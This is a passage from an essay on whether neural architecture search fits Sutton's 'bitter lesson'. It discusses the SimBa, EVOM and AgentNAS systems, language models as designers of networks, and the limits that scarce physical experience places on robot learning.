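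The opposing argument has a similar weakness, because a general-purpose network does not automatically benefit from more computation. Before SimBa, using ten times as much computation on a larger dense network could easily have made a robot-control agent worse. Whether a learner improves with more computation therefore depends partly on its architecture.

Architecture search can follow the bitter lesson by looking for designs that keep improving as networks grow and training lengthens, but most searches do not measure this improvement. EVOM, for example, ranked designs after 100,000 steps. Measuring it requires training each candidate at two or more sizes or budgets, which proxy evaluation avoids to save computation.

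Brooks argues that learning has only moved the human work, because for most problems a person still has to design a suitable network and training regime. Advocates of search can agree and offer to automate the design. But Brooks also wants people to count everything a solution uses, including human ingenuity and energy, and the same accounting has to apply to search. He is also concerned about chips built for particular network structures. An unusual architecture may be better in theory but run slowly on hardware made for common ones, much as the equivariant transformer used its hardware less efficiently than the ordinary one.

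### What people may still design

Whether human work on architectures goes against the bitter lesson depends on how strictly the lesson is read. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on computation have historically outperformed those relying on human knowledge. The hard reading leaves no reason to look for better architectures, by hand or automatically. It is also difficult to reconcile with the failure of large dense networks in reinforcement learning.

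Sutton's recent statements support the soft reading. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he says that AI needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation, and that prior knowledge and learning should work together. Similarly, a reader argues in a comment published by Econlib in February 2026 that wanting better, nearly universal architectures does not refute the bitter lesson.

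This suggests separating knowledge about a problem from knowledge about learning. SimBa's residual paths and normalization are the second kind, since they help gradient descent on any task. A study of actor-critic agents, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson*, supports this distinction, since general methods for stabilising gradient-based learning did significantly better across a variety of environments than improvements specific to reinforcement learning. The two kinds of knowledge are not always easy to separate, however, because an assumption about one type of data, such as the one convolution makes about images, can also hold for an enormous range of problems.

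Sutton also believes that people currently do a great deal of hidden searching. In a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether deep networks generalise well. Sutton replied that gradient descent only makes a network solve the problems it has seen. He said that when a representation transfers well to new situations, it is because researchers kept trying things until they found one that did. If he is right, the second premise of the argument for search is true and automation is needed.

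In July 2026, Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company to start Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He plans to build one learner that replaces its own units and adjusts a separate learning rate for every weight, and does not propose an outer loop. When Sequoia Capital asked whether a single mind would learn everything, Sutton answered that there would be many minds with "a single design". People would still create that design, but Sutton is betting that it would be general enough that they would not need a different one for each problem.

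### Language models as architects

When a language model writes networks as code, the search doesn't need a hand-made list of operations, but it draws on knowledge from the literature instead, as AgentNAS did with its Fourier neural operator. Rogers asks of language models in general, "whose knowledge is it?" In these searches, it comes largely from the researchers whose papers and code the model was trained on.

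When Sequoia Capital asked Sutton whether language models fit the bitter lesson, he called them both a positive and a negative example. They use enormous amounts of computation, but he expects them to be limited eventually because the supply of human text is finite. For architecture search with language models, this would mean fast progress on problems that resemble published ones and slower progress elsewhere. The evidence so far is thin but consistent with this. For example, AgentNAS had the best result on a smaller share of tasks when given no description of the problem.

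A system that starts from human knowledge can still surpass it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe how AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They argue that performance hits a ceiling when people judge an agent's actions in advance instead of measuring the consequences. Architecture search measures consequences by training and scoring each design, so a design can win even if every expert would have rejected it.

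AlphaProof's network learned from its new proofs, whereas the language model in AgentNAS uses earlier scores to plan the next round but never updates its weights, so it keeps nothing it learned about architectures after the search ends. Training the model on the results of its own experiments would fit the bitter lesson better, but it would take a very large number of training runs.

The bitter lesson depends on human effort growing slowly while computation grows exponentially. Patel asked Sutton whether it would still hold if AI systems could do the work of researchers, since the supply of careful, problem-specific design would then grow with computation too. Sutton replied that AlphaZero improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge, and asked why an agent that learns so well from experience would want expertise from other agents. His reply answers the question for playing Go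 but not for designing networks, because people designed AlphaZero's architecture. Sutton also conceded that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and may not apply to the next 70.

### When experience stays expensive

The bitter lesson assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper, but cheaper computation does not make a robot arm move faster. A robot would need 19 days for EVOM's search, and it would still need 19 days in ten years even if computation became a hundred times cheaper. Ten robots could finish in two days, but someone would have to buy and maintain them. The premise therefore fails for physical experience and for any method that depends on large amounts of it.

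The machine-learning researcher Max Welling raised this problem within weeks of Sutton's essay. He argued that human assumptions are unnecessary when data are plentiful, but that human knowledge has to fill the gaps when data are short (Clark 2019, *Import AI 143*). His example was self-driving cars, which might need some built-in understanding of physics. *Headroom for AI development* makes a related case for architectures that learn efficiently, and lists robot demonstrations among the areas where collecting enough data is difficult or impossible.

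Welling's remedy works only if someone has the relevant domain knowledge. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind as saying that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. In physics, researchers know the symmetries exactly and gain a lot by building them in. When the structure is unknown and steps are scarce, there are too few data to learn it easily and no expert can supply it.

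Silver and Sutton acknowledge that progress based on physical experience can go no faster than actions in the real world, and give the example of drug trials, which nobody can complete overnight. They suggest this could be a safety benefit because it would limit how quickly AI could improve itself. They also observe that reinforcement learning's earlier successes came mostly in simulators. In simulators, as with AlphaProof's proof checker, computation produces the experience, so each step costs less as computation gets cheaper, and the original argument applies.

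The obvious way around the problem is to train in a simulator and move the result to a real machine. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton's co-founder Khurram Javed objects that engineers have to build the simulator and correct it whenever it turns out to be wrong. An architecture search inside such a simulator depends on human knowledge of the problem, even if its search space contains none. If the simulator leaves out friction or wear, the search may select a network suited to conditions without them.

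Javed wants the agent to learn its own simulator from experience and keep correcting it, much as DreamerV3 does with its world model. In principle, a search could train many candidate architectures inside one learned model without taking new steps in the real environment. But the candidates would all be exposed to the same model errors, and some might score well by exploiting them, so the finalists would still need real-environment tests.

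When experience is scarce, a modified lesson would favour methods that use plentiful computation to learn more from each step. Predictive losses, larger networks and extra updates all do this. When Patel asked Sutton whether reward carries enough information for everything an agent has to learn, Sutton answered that an agent learns its model of the world from all its sensations, of which reward is a small part. But computation can replace experience only up to a point. In the formula that Fu and colleagues fitted for the crawling humanoid, more computation reduces the experience needed from 637,000 steps (almost nine hours) toward a floor of 51,100 steps (about 43 minutes). That floor is an extrapolation well beyond the settings they tested.

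An ordinary outer loop instead uses more environment steps to find a better learner. It fits the modified lesson only when candidates share experience, as in SEARL, or when many later tasks reuse the result. Reuse also favours keeping one architecture because, as Sutton told Patel, people can copy a trained digital agent, so each new one can start with everything the last one learned. Copying only the architecture leaves out what the agent learned. Changing an experienced agent's architecture makes its old weights hard to reuse, and passing on its behaviour through imitation, as in BG-PBT, takes extra environment steps.
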